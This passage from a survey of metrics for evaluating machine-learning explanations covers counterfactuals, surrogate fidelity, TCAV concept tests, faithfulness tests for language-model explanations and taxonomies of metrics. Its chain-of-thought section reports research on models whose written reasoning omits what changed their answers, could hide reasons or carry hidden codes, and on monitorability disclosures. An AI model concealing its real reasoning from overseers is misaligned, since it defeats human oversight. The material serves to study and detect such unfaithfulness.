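The choice of cases to average over can also distort a comparison. *FlowCF* averages sparsity and proximity over valid counterfactuals only, which is reasonable, since the distance to a change that doesn't work is of little use. But suppose one method finds a counterfactual for all 1,000 refused loan applicants at an average distance of 2.0, and another succeeds only for the 400 who nearly got the loan, at an average distance of 1.0. The second method looks twice as good because its average leaves out the hard cases. The method that Liedeker and colleagues used failed on a similar scale, finding valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms and 25 of 60 heart patients. A fairer comparison would average over only the inputs for which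 every method succeeded, and report validity alongside the results.

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets. Methods that changed few features usually also stayed close to the input, so the disagreement between C and D is possible but not typical. More diverse sets of counterfactuals were often less plausible, because strongly related features can be changed realistically in only a few ways.

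Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a way to handle such conflicts without a single score. A program collects counterfactuals from several methods and discards any that another one beats on at least one criterion and equals or beats on the rest. C and D would both remain, since each is better on one criterion. If too many remain, the program picks the one nearest to an ideal point that has the best value on every criterion. This last step requires a distance measure, so it still depends on how the criteria are scaled.

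### Surrogate models: fidelity is not accuracy

The fidelity of a surrogate is its agreement with the complex model, and 34 of the publications that Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed proposed some version of this metric. People easily confuse it with accuracy, which is agreement with the true outcomes. Suppose a lender's model is right about 850 of 1,000 past loans and wrong about 150, and two decision trees try to imitate it:

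| | Tree P | Tree Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model where the model is right (850 loans) | 830 | 820 |
| Agrees with the model where the model is wrong (150 loans) | 130 | 40 |
| Fidelity | (830 + 130)/1,000 = 96% | (820 + 40)/1,000 = 86% |
| Accuracy | (830 + 20)/1,000 = 85% | (820 + 110)/1,000 = 93% |

With only two possible decisions, a tree that disagrees with a wrong model must be right, so the 20 and the 110 count towards accuracy. P is the better explanation because it reproduces most of the model's mistakes, even though Q is the better predictor and the lender might do well to use it instead of the model. Dembinsky and colleagues leave accuracy out of their framework for this reason.

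High agreement can also mean little when one class is rare. If the model refuses only 50 applicants in 1,000, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals. Some researchers therefore calculate fidelity separately for each class, which would give this surrogate 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals.

The alarm, max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. LIME's surrogate, fitted to all eight combinations of sensors as before, is 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.4·x3. Its output is always off by 0.25, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0625. If the alarm rings at an output of 1 or more, the surrogate correctly predicts whether it rings in six of the eight cases, and fails when one smoke detector is on and the other two sensors are off. A surrogate that always predicts ringing would also be correct in six cases.

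For local surrogates such as LIME's, researchers often measure fidelity only in a neighbourhood of the input. If the neighbourhood of (1, 1, 1) contains the inputs with at most one sensor off, the LIME surrogate is always right. So is the surrogate that always predicts ringing, because no input in that neighbourhood silences the alarm. A local fidelity score means little unless the neighbourhood includes inputs on both sides of the decision boundary.

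Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a surrogate relies on the same features as the original model. With the twin smoke detectors, a surrogate can match every recorded output while using the wrong one. Dembinsky and colleagues list two checks for this. One explains both models with a method such as SHAP and counts how many of the top features they share, and the other compares the two models' counterfactuals. Both checks share the weaknesses of the explanation method they use. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which high fidelity was a poor guide to correctness. Rule-producing methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew.

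### Rules and model size

A single rule can serve as a surrogate for part of a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule that is almost enough to guarantee it, such as "if x1 is on, the alarm rings". Two numbers describe such a rule:

precision = share of the inputs satisfying the rule for which the model makes the stated prediction

coverage = share of all inputs that satisfy the rule

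This coverage describes one rule, not the share of inputs that a method can explain. If each sensor is on half the time, independently of the others, rules for the alarm score as follows:

| The alarm rings ... | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| if x1 is on | 100% | 50% |
| if x1 and x3 are on | 100% | 25% |
| if x3 is on | 75% | 50% |
| always | 75% | 100% |

Adding x3 to the first rule halves its coverage without raising its precision. The third rule has a precision of 75%, which is no better than always predicting that the alarm rings, since it rings 75% of the time. A rule's precision should therefore be reported alongside the precision of always predicting the same outcome.

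Coverage and precision both depend on the inputs used to calculate them. With twin detectors, the rule "if x2 is on" has a precision of 100% for a model that only uses x1. The two terms originally described people's predictions. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), coverage is how often people think they can predict the model, and precision is how often those predictions are right. The computed versions assume the reader applies the rule exactly.

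Size matters more for surrogates than for most explanations, because a large enough surrogate can imitate any model. A decision tree with a separate leaf for every past application would match all the model's recorded decisions but would be too large to read. Besides counting leaves or rules, researchers may measure how often several rules apply to the same input, since overlapping rules can be redundant or contradict each other.

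It makes sense to report a surrogate tree's fidelity at each size. A tree with no splits matches the alarm's decision in six of eight cases. Adding a split on x1 leaves the count at six, but then adding a split on x2 raises it to eight. Someone who stopped after the first split would wrongly conclude that x1 was useless.

### Is the concept there, and does the model use it?

An explanation that credits "stripes" for the prediction "zebra" makes two claims. The network must represent stripes somewhere in its internal activations, and the representation must affect the output. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), tests them in this order:

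1. Collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and record the activations that each produces in one layer of the network.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its accuracy on pictures it has not seen shows how clearly the layer represents stripes.
3. Take the direction in which the classifier's score for stripes rises fastest. This is the concept activation vector, v.
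4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a tiny step in that direction: sensitivity = gradient · v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score.

If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so this picture counts as positive. A concept can pass the second step and still have no effect on the output. For example, a lender's network might represent an applicant's region because region correlates with income, even though the later layers don't use it.

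Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. TCAV therefore repeats the calculation, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test removed it.

The score counts signs and ignores sizes. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for every zebra scores 1, while one with a sensitivity of 5 for 60% of zebras and −0.001 for the rest scores 0.6. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that this also makes the score unstable. If a concept has almost no influence, its sensitivity hovers around zero, and tiny errors in v turn a positive into a negative. More pictures make v more precise, but the sign can stay as unpredictable as a coin toss. They replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

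α-TCAV score = average over the pictures of Φ(α · sensitivity)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. A sensitivity of zero now counts as one half. Researchers usually steadied the score by dividing the pictures into groups, computing a vector for each and averaging the results. Schnoor and colleagues find that using all the pictures for one vector is generally better.

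A stable concept vector may still represent the wrong thing. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for the same concept can have different effects in different layers, mix several concepts, or depend on where in the image the concept appears. For example, a vector for "stripes" trained mostly on pictures of animals might partly represent "animal".

Even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may leave most of a prediction unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of the model's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available:

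completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

The first term requires training a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, which are then fed to the rest of the original model. If the original model is right 80% of the time, the version limited to the concepts 74% and guessing 50%, the completeness is (74 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.8.

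Their example of why this is needed is a model that checks whether an odd number of on-off concepts are on. Knowing all but one of the concepts doesn't help predict the output, so completeness drops from 1 to 0 when a single concept is missing. TCAV may overlook such concepts because the effect of each one depends on all the others.

The formula uses the true labels, so it has the same weakness as Tree Q's 93%. The version limited to concepts could be right on different cases than the model and still score well. Measuring how often that version and the model make the same prediction would test fidelity better.

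Recent work has also adapted feature-removal tests to concepts. *FACE* (2025) deletes concepts from the internal representation in order of importance, or restores them to a blank one, and records the accuracy at each step. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps or removes the top concepts and compares the result with doing the same to an equal number of concepts chosen at random from those that contributed to the prediction. This is a stricter control than choosing from all concepts, most of which may do nothing. Deleting a concept raises the same problems with baselines and unfamiliar inputs as deleting a pixel.

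### Scoring a method on its own objective

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* finds counterfactuals by minimising

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and λ sets how much reaching it matters. The first term is validity in a softer form and the second is proximity, so a method built this way should do well on both metrics. Later methods have more terms. *CounterFlowNet* trains its generator with a reward that has separate weights for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, and then reports scores for all four. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) optimises validity and similarity directly, restricts its search to plausible changes, and lists all three among its evaluation metrics.

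Other types of explanation have the same problem, because their metrics can measure what the methods were designed to optimise. Surrogates are trained to match the model's outputs, and their developers report how well they match. According to the documentation of Alibi, a software library, the search for an anchor tries to maximise coverage. Yeh and colleagues propose both a completeness score and a method of finding concepts that optimises it. Stefanowski observes that papers on new counterfactual methods generally show them beating earlier ones on selected metrics.

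If a constraint is important enough to build into a method, it is reasonable to report whether the counterfactuals satisfy it. Applicants need counterfactuals that work and that don't require them to become younger, so these figures matter even when the method aimed for them. A method can also fail to meet its constraints, as happened with the 870 mushrooms that had no valid counterfactual.

This reply justifies reporting the scores but not using them to rank methods. In *CounterFlowNet*, lowering the weight on plausibility improved proximity and sparsity but made plausibility worse. A developer can therefore move a method up one ranking and down another just by changing the weights, and a comparison on proximity mostly shows which developers gave it the most weight.

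An independent check has to use something that played no part in the search for counterfactuals. The weakest kind measures the same property with a different formula, because a method whose counterfactuals are diverse by one formula will usually do well by another. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) scores diversity with a different formula from the one it optimises, and also reports sparsity, which its objective leaves out.

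The same paper has a better test of whether someone can learn about the model from the counterfactuals. It labels a new input with the counterfactual's prediction if the input is closer to a counterfactual than to the original, and with the original's prediction otherwise. It then compares these labels with the model's real predictions on 1,000 random inputs at each of three distances from the original. The labelling rule stands in for a person who generalises from the examples, though real people may generalise differently.

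A second model can reveal counterfactuals that exploit a quirk of the first. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* that common metrics gave good scores to tiny image changes that alter a network's prediction without making the picture look like the new class. Such changes are valid and very close to the input. The oracle score uses another classifier trained on the same task. In the version used by Liedeker and colleagues, the score is the product of the two models' probabilities for the desired class. If the first model assigns 0.9 and the second 0.2, the counterfactual scores 0.18, while probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 give a score of 0.56. Liedeker and colleagues also found that people's ratings generally had little to do with any of these metrics.

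A counterfactual with a low oracle score still changes the first model's prediction, which an engineer looking for weaknesses needs to know. The score is therefore better evidence of plausibility than of fidelity. For an applicant, the lender's next model may be a more useful second model to test against. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a test that makes small changes to the model's weights and counts how many counterfactuals stay valid, which matters if the lender retrains the model while the applicant is paying off the debt.

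Neither test shows whether the change could actually happen. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) compares counterfactuals with the output of a causal model, a set of equations for how the features influence one another, and finds that the two conflict. For D, such a model would add a year to the applicant's age as well as to their time in the job, and the lender's model might then refuse the loan. The check requires knowing the causal equations, which is realistic in a simulation but rare for loans.

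Surrogates need at least a test on inputs that were not used to fit them. For concepts, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* goes further and determines by experiment what the network uses. Its networks learned to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from captioned photographs, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. If a network's accuracy stayed high when the captions were removed, it had relied on the picture. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers some relied on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results, which were obtained without using the concept vectors.

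## Metrics for explanations written in ordinary language

A sentence such as "The application failed because the debts are high for this income" assigns no number to debt or income, so a program can't compute its infidelity or draw a deletion curve. Such an explanation may also contain words that aren't in the input. A language model, a network trained to produce text, can also write a fluent reason that played no part in its answer.

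Dembinsky and colleagues found that published work had applied only two of their 41 groups of metrics to text. One of the two measures continuity. They think researchers could adapt another 15 groups for text, but none of the 41 is specific to it. They exclude text that only puts an attribution into words, because a program can score the attribution itself.

Text can describe some models more accurately than attributions can. Suppose an alarm rings when max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3 is at least 1, where x1 and x2 are the readings of two smoke detectors. The sentence "Either smoke detector alone would have set off the alarm" is exactly true, but no list of three attribution scores predicts the effect of removing every combination of inputs.

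Usually, nobody knows the process that led a language model to its answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes the common solution, which is to change the input, observe the effect on the answer, and automatically check whether the explanation accounts for that effect.

### Inserting a word

Suppose a model is given the sentence "The applicant is a nurse with €12,000 of debt" and approves the loan. A program then inserts the word "temporary" before "nurse", and the model rejects the loan with the explanation "The debts are too high." The inserted word changed the decision, but the explanation doesn't mention it, so the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. If the decision had stayed the same, the test would not have shown whether the explanation was faithful.

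Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced this test. They trained a second network to suggest insertions that would change the answer, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Each method tried four words at each of four positions. The test gives two scores:

- the share of changed answers whose new explanation leaves out the inserted word
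- the share of all inputs for which the program finds such a case

The insertions changed one model's answers to 67% of common-sense questions, and 88% of those changes exposed an unfaithful explanation, which amounts to 59% of all the questions. The models were versions of T5-base, which is very small by current standards, but the test is still in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has a language model write insertions that make sense in context, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses random adjectives.

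The second score depends on how thoroughly the program searches, because a single unfaithful explanation counts against an input. If each insertion had an independent 5% chance of exposing one, one attempt would flag 5% of inputs and 16 attempts would flag 56%. Scores are therefore comparable only if the searches were equally thorough.

The test can also pass a bad explanation or fail a good one. An explanation that repeated the entire application would pass because it would contain every inserted word, although it would explain nothing. An explanation that replaced "temporary" with "insecure job" would fail a simple word match, though Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no such paraphrases. They also acknowledge that an inserted word may work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input.

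Their other test resembles sufficiency. They build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model gives the same answer. If "a nurse with high debts" was the stated reason for a refusal, an application containing only those words should also be refused. In a task where the model had to pick the sentence that contradicts common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed the test. This test is harder to apply widely, because a program has to turn free text into a valid input. Atanasova and colleagues could do this for less than half of the cases in one dataset of sentence pairs.

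### Planting a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. A planted hint can test whether it leaves something out:

1. Ask "Which planet has the most known moons?" The model answers "Saturn".
2. Ask again, adding "A professor I know thinks it's Jupiter." The model now answers "Jupiter".
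3. Read the reasoning. If it argues that Jupiter's gravity captures the most moons and never mentions the professor, it has left out what changed the answer.

The score is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In a careful version, evaluators ask each question several times, because a model's answers can vary without any hint.

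One problem with hint tests is that hints may change fewer answers in better models, which leaves fewer cases to score. If a hint changes 100 of a model's 1,000 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 40 of those cases, the score is 40%. If the hint changes only five of a newer model's answers, that model's score is based on five cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It also affects tests that look for reasoning errors, because models make fewer of these errors as they improve.

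Hints are also a narrow kind of influence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. A model could therefore learn to acknowledge hints without becoming much better at explaining itself.

Karvonen and colleagues look for influences that nobody planted. Their program runs a model on real user conversations, picks out surprising behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had misled it. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. The program also found cases where a reasoning model's chain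 of thought was unfaithful.

### Shortening or corrupting the reasoning

Hints test whether the reasoning leaves something out. A different question is whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. Take the problem "Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31" and answers 31. Researchers can interfere in several ways:

- They can cut the text off after the first sentence and ask for the answer immediately.
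- They can change 36 to 38 and let the model continue. If it relies on the text, it should now answer 33.
- They can reword the text without changing its meaning. A worse result would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.

Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) is an early source of these tests. If the answer stays at 31 however the text is changed, the model probably worked it out without the text, even if the written sum is a correct way to solve the problem.

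*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one sentence of reasoning at a time to test whether the answer depends on it (necessity), and presents each sentence alone to test whether it is enough to produce the answer (sufficiency). It covers 16 models and two tasks, judging the sentiment of reviews and solving maths problems. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18% on necessity, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, depended more on their reasoning steps.

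The egg problem shows why a low necessity score is weak evidence that reasoning is unfaithful. If the program deletes "3 × 12 = 36" but leaves "36 − 5 = 31", the answer will stay the same, although the model may have needed the first sentence to write the second. The second sentence is also sufficient by itself, because it contains the answer. According to the paper, faithful reasoning should have high necessity and low sufficiency, so this sound calculation could fail both tests. When only one sentence is removed, the remaining ones may carry the same information. Cutting off everything after a given point avoids this problem.

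A model can also pass these tests while giving a misleading explanation. In the planet example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to write a bad argument about gravity, which may then have produced the answer. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would look faithful even though it doesn't mention the professor's opinion.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend a set of tests instead of a single score. Adding hints to the prompt can reveal reasons made up after the fact, interfering with the chain of thought can reveal text that the model doesn't rely on, and rewording it can reveal hidden codes. They reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a full set. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish evaluations of faithfulness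 but measure it differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports.

The published results are mixed. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, consistently show some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. OpenAI also found that the model is substantially better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that this ability doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, but a model would probably need it in order to deliberately hide its reasons.

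### Predicting the model from its explanation

Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on other inputs. An explanation that contains real information about the model should make those predictions more accurate. The observer can be a person or, for an automatic score, a second language model.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) separates two properties of an explanation. Precision is how often the predictions drawn from the explanation are right, and generality is how far it applies beyond the original input. For example, "I refused because the debt exceeds a third of the income" allows predictions about many applicants, while "I refused after considering all the circumstances" allows hardly any.

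High accuracy alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the observer may have guessed well without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues use the same design and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

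A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the observer.

For the alarm at (1, 1, 1), there are seven other combinations of sensors, and the alarm rings in five of them. An observer who always predicts ringing is right 5/7 of the time. The table compares two explanations of why it rang, assuming that the observer takes each one literally:

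| Explanation | Correct predictions | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 7 | – |
| "At least one smoke detector was on" | 7 of 7 | (1 − 5/7)/(2/7) = 1 |
| "The heat sensor was on" | 3 of 7 | (3/7 − 5/7)/(2/7) = −1 |

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the questions in each pair came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. They also improved them more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that the models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

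The share of explanations that misled all five observers ranged from 6% to 15% among the ten models for which the paper lists it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

Using real records avoids strange inputs but makes some errors impossible to catch, such as crediting the wrong twin smoke detector. The choice of inputs therefore matters as much here as for infidelity.

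Karvonen and colleagues applied the same idea to tools that read a model's internal activations. The observer saw a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved the observer's predictions, although similar tools had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

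### A benchmark of 41 scenarios

Language models also write explanations of other models. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations in Crafter, a computer game about gathering resources and surviving. The researchers trained one player to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Their benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a player, a game situation and a question such as "When will the model sleep?"

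A language model answers the question using explanation tools such as SHAP. The same model then acts as the evaluator and draws five predictions from the answer. Each prediction consists of a change to the game situation and the action the player should take as a result. The program makes the change, runs the player and checks whether it takes the predicted action. The score is the share of correct predictions.

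Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones by running the player on changed situations, and removes those that fail. It scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best other method. A version that revised its draft without testing the claims scored 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests, not the rewriting.

FAX has an advantage on this benchmark because it checks claims in much the same way. The comparison is still useful, since explanations should pass such checks, but it doesn't show that FAX would lead on a different kind of test. Each explanation also determines its own test questions, so a cautious explanation may get easier ones. Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

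On well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model that used no explanation tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, where chance is 0.5. The language model could probably guess that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes without knowing anything about the classifier. A high simulation score on well-known data may therefore reflect general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the accuracy achieved without an explanation.

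### Two metrics that disagree on half the cases

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two existing faithfulness metrics to the same explanations, which four language models had written for their own answers. The first metric averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model generates from it
- whether the model's prediction changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support another answer
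- whether the model notices that information is missing after the program removes important words from the input

The second metric uses only one check. It edits the explanation slightly to support another answer and gives it to the model with the original question. If the model switches to that answer, the explanation counts as faithful.

Averaged over six datasets and four models, the two metrics disagreed on whether an explanation was faithful 50.4% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. This figure depends on a cut-off, because the first metric gives a graded score and Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter in each dataset as faithful. The direction of disagreement varied by task. On school maths problems, 119 of an average 129 disagreements were explanations that only the first metric classed as faithful, while on questions about causes, 70 of 102 were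 explanations that only the second did.

The second metric can count an unfaithful explanation as faithful. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation cites high debts. If the explanation is edited to say that the debts are low and the loan should go through, the model may approve the loan. The original explanation would then count as faithful, although the test has only shown that the model follows text it is given.

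### When a language model does the rating

A language model can also rate explanations directly, for example by scoring how satisfying they are from 1 to 5. Whether this is still functionality-grounded evaluation depends on which part of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition matters most.

Having a language model rate explanations is cheap and requires no human subjects, and other researchers can repeat the test with the same model and instructions. Dembinsky and colleagues describe functionality-grounded evaluation as a set of automatic or semi-automatic metrics, which would include such ratings. But the definition also requires a formal measure of quality, and there is none for how "satisfying" an explanation is. A rating of 4 is informative only if it matches what people would have answered, so the language model is a substitute for a participant in a human-grounded study.

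Whether a metric that uses a language model is functionality-grounded depends on what determines the score. In the Crafter benchmark, a language model makes predictions, which are checked against the player's actual moves. This metric is functionality-grounded, but its result depends partly on the language model, so a report should name the model. When the score is the language model's own opinion, the metric is a prediction of human ratings.

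The same simulation score can also support two different claims, depending on whether the observer is a person or a language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulation with either observer as a special case of faithfulness, but uses it to measure usefulness and tests both. If a language model predicts the explained model's behavior successfully, this shows that the text contains information about that model, but only a test with people can show that they can use it.

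Evidence on how well language models match human raters is mixed. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and two language models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, the same iris flowers to identify, with different explanations or none. Both groups also rated the explanations on five statements, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." Wang and colleagues concluded that the language models could assess explanations on such ratings but were not ready to replace people. Newer models may do better, but Kenny and colleagues' more recent comparison with published user studies was also inconclusive.

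Models' agreement with people also varies with the task. Bavaresco and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, tested models on 20 language datasets with human annotations and found that agreement differed greatly between datasets. A model's close agreement with people on one kind of explanation is therefore little reason to trust its ratings of another.

Even a rater that matched people perfectly could miss unfaithful explanations, because people can't see whether an explanation is faithful either. In the Crafter benchmark, a language model also rated the explanations for fluency and relevance. Explanations from the version of FAX without checking scored 0.99 on both, but only 17% of the predictions drawn from them were correct.

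## How the metrics are classified

Counting variants, Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 published metrics for explanations. Several research groups have tried to put such metrics in order, and their schemes differ mainly in what they sort by. The deletion curve, which removes features in order of importance and records the model's output, has a place under each of four principles:

- Property measured: it measures fidelity.
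- What the metric needs or alters: it needs access to the model and alters the input, but it leaves the model unchanged.
- Kind of explanation: it works with feature attributions, because it requires a ranking of features.
- Stage of explaining: it tests whether a program has produced true information about the model. Other metrics concern the later stage, in which a person makes sense of that information.

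Two metrics can belong to the same class under one principle and to different classes under another. Some metrics that alter the input measure fidelity, but the local Lipschitz estimate alters the input to measure continuity. A test with planted features also measures fidelity, but it requires specially built data.

### Earlier schemes

The simplest scheme, which Zhou and colleagues (not the group that planted features in images) proposed in 2021, divides explainability into interpretability and fidelity. They based it on a taxonomy by Markus and colleagues, and Dembinsky and colleagues summarise it. Interpretability covers clarity, parsimony and broadness, which is how generally an explanation applies. Fidelity covers completeness and soundness (correctness). The division roughly follows the two stages of explaining and is easy to remember, but it has no property for continuity or consistency,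 so it is unclear where the local Lipschitz estimate belongs.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, proposed a longer list called the Co-12 properties, because all twelve names begin with "Co":

| Part of the explanation | Property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Is the explanation true to the model? |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
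| Content | Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| Content | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| Content | Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this prediction from the alternatives? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Are its features, and the way they interact, easy to understand? |
| Presentation | Compactness | How long is it? |
| Presentation | Composition | How does it present the information? |
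| Presentation | Confidence | Does it include accurate information about uncertainty? |
| User | Context | Is it relevant to the user's needs? |
| User | Coherence | Does it fit what people already know and believe? |
| User | Controllability | Can the user influence it? |

In this classification, output-completeness is how closely an explanation matches the model's predictions, and reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working it describes. For example, if two smoke detectors give identical readings throughout the recorded data and the model uses only one, a surrogate that relies on the other can have perfect output-completeness on that data but still misdescribe the model's reasoning.

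Nauta and colleagues used the list to review papers from twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33% supported it only with individual examples, and 58% (181 papers) evaluated it quantitatively. Of those 181, 73 measured only one property, often coherence, and another 56 measured two. Coherence is another name for plausibility, so many papers with a quantitative evaluation had not tested whether their explanations were true to the model.

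However, computed metrics cannot cover all twelve properties. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out controllability because the only measure Nauta and colleagues found for it depends on user feedback. They also leave out composition, which describes a format, and confidence, which they regard as extra information that would itself need evaluating.

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, with metrics in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in the toolkit, all for feature attributions, while a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms advertises more than 35.

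The categories suit software because metrics in the same category tend to have similar requirements. Localisation metrics, for example, need a mask that marks the right region, and randomisation metrics need a model whose weights the program can change. But the scheme mixes qualities of an explanation (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) with kinds of test (localisation, randomisation and "axiomatic"). *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine several types of data, uses all six categories as subdivisions of "objective evaluation" in a larger scheme.

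The most detailed of the earlier schemes comes from Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. They started with 11,884 search results, kept 65 papers about explanations of single predictions on tabular data, and identified 20 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
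| Fidelity to the model | Internal correctness, external correctness, completeness, necessity, sufficiency, descriptive accuracy |
| Invariance | Similarity, sensitivity, separability, synonymity |
| Fidelity to the ground truth | Coverage, realism of the explanation, realism of synthetic data |
| Complexity | Computation time, parsimony |
| Safety | Resistance to manipulation, fairness between subgroups |
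| Usefulness in an application | Suitability for the task, help in spotting wrong predictions, degree of explainability |

Some of these criteria are missing from the other schemes. Fairness between subgroups compares the quality of explanations for different groups of people. If a lender's explanations had an average entropy of 1.0 for men and 2.0 for women, the women's explanations would be less concise. Realism of synthetic data tests a step before the explanation. LIME generates inputs near the one it explains, and the criterion is whether they resemble real data.

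Velmurugan and colleagues renamed several criteria because the existing names were inconsistent. They found nine names for internal correctness, which is whether the explanation identifies the features the model uses, and ten for external correctness, which is whether the explanation leads to the same predictions as the model. "Fidelity" was used for both. They replaced the ambiguous term "stability" with "similarity" for agreement between repeated runs and "sensitivity" for agreement between similar inputs. However, "sensitivity" is also ambiguous. In one of the earlier schemes listed in their own table, it means that a feature gets a non-zero attribution exactly when it affects the model, although they write that they know of no other meaning in the field.

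### The 2026 review and its three-part scheme

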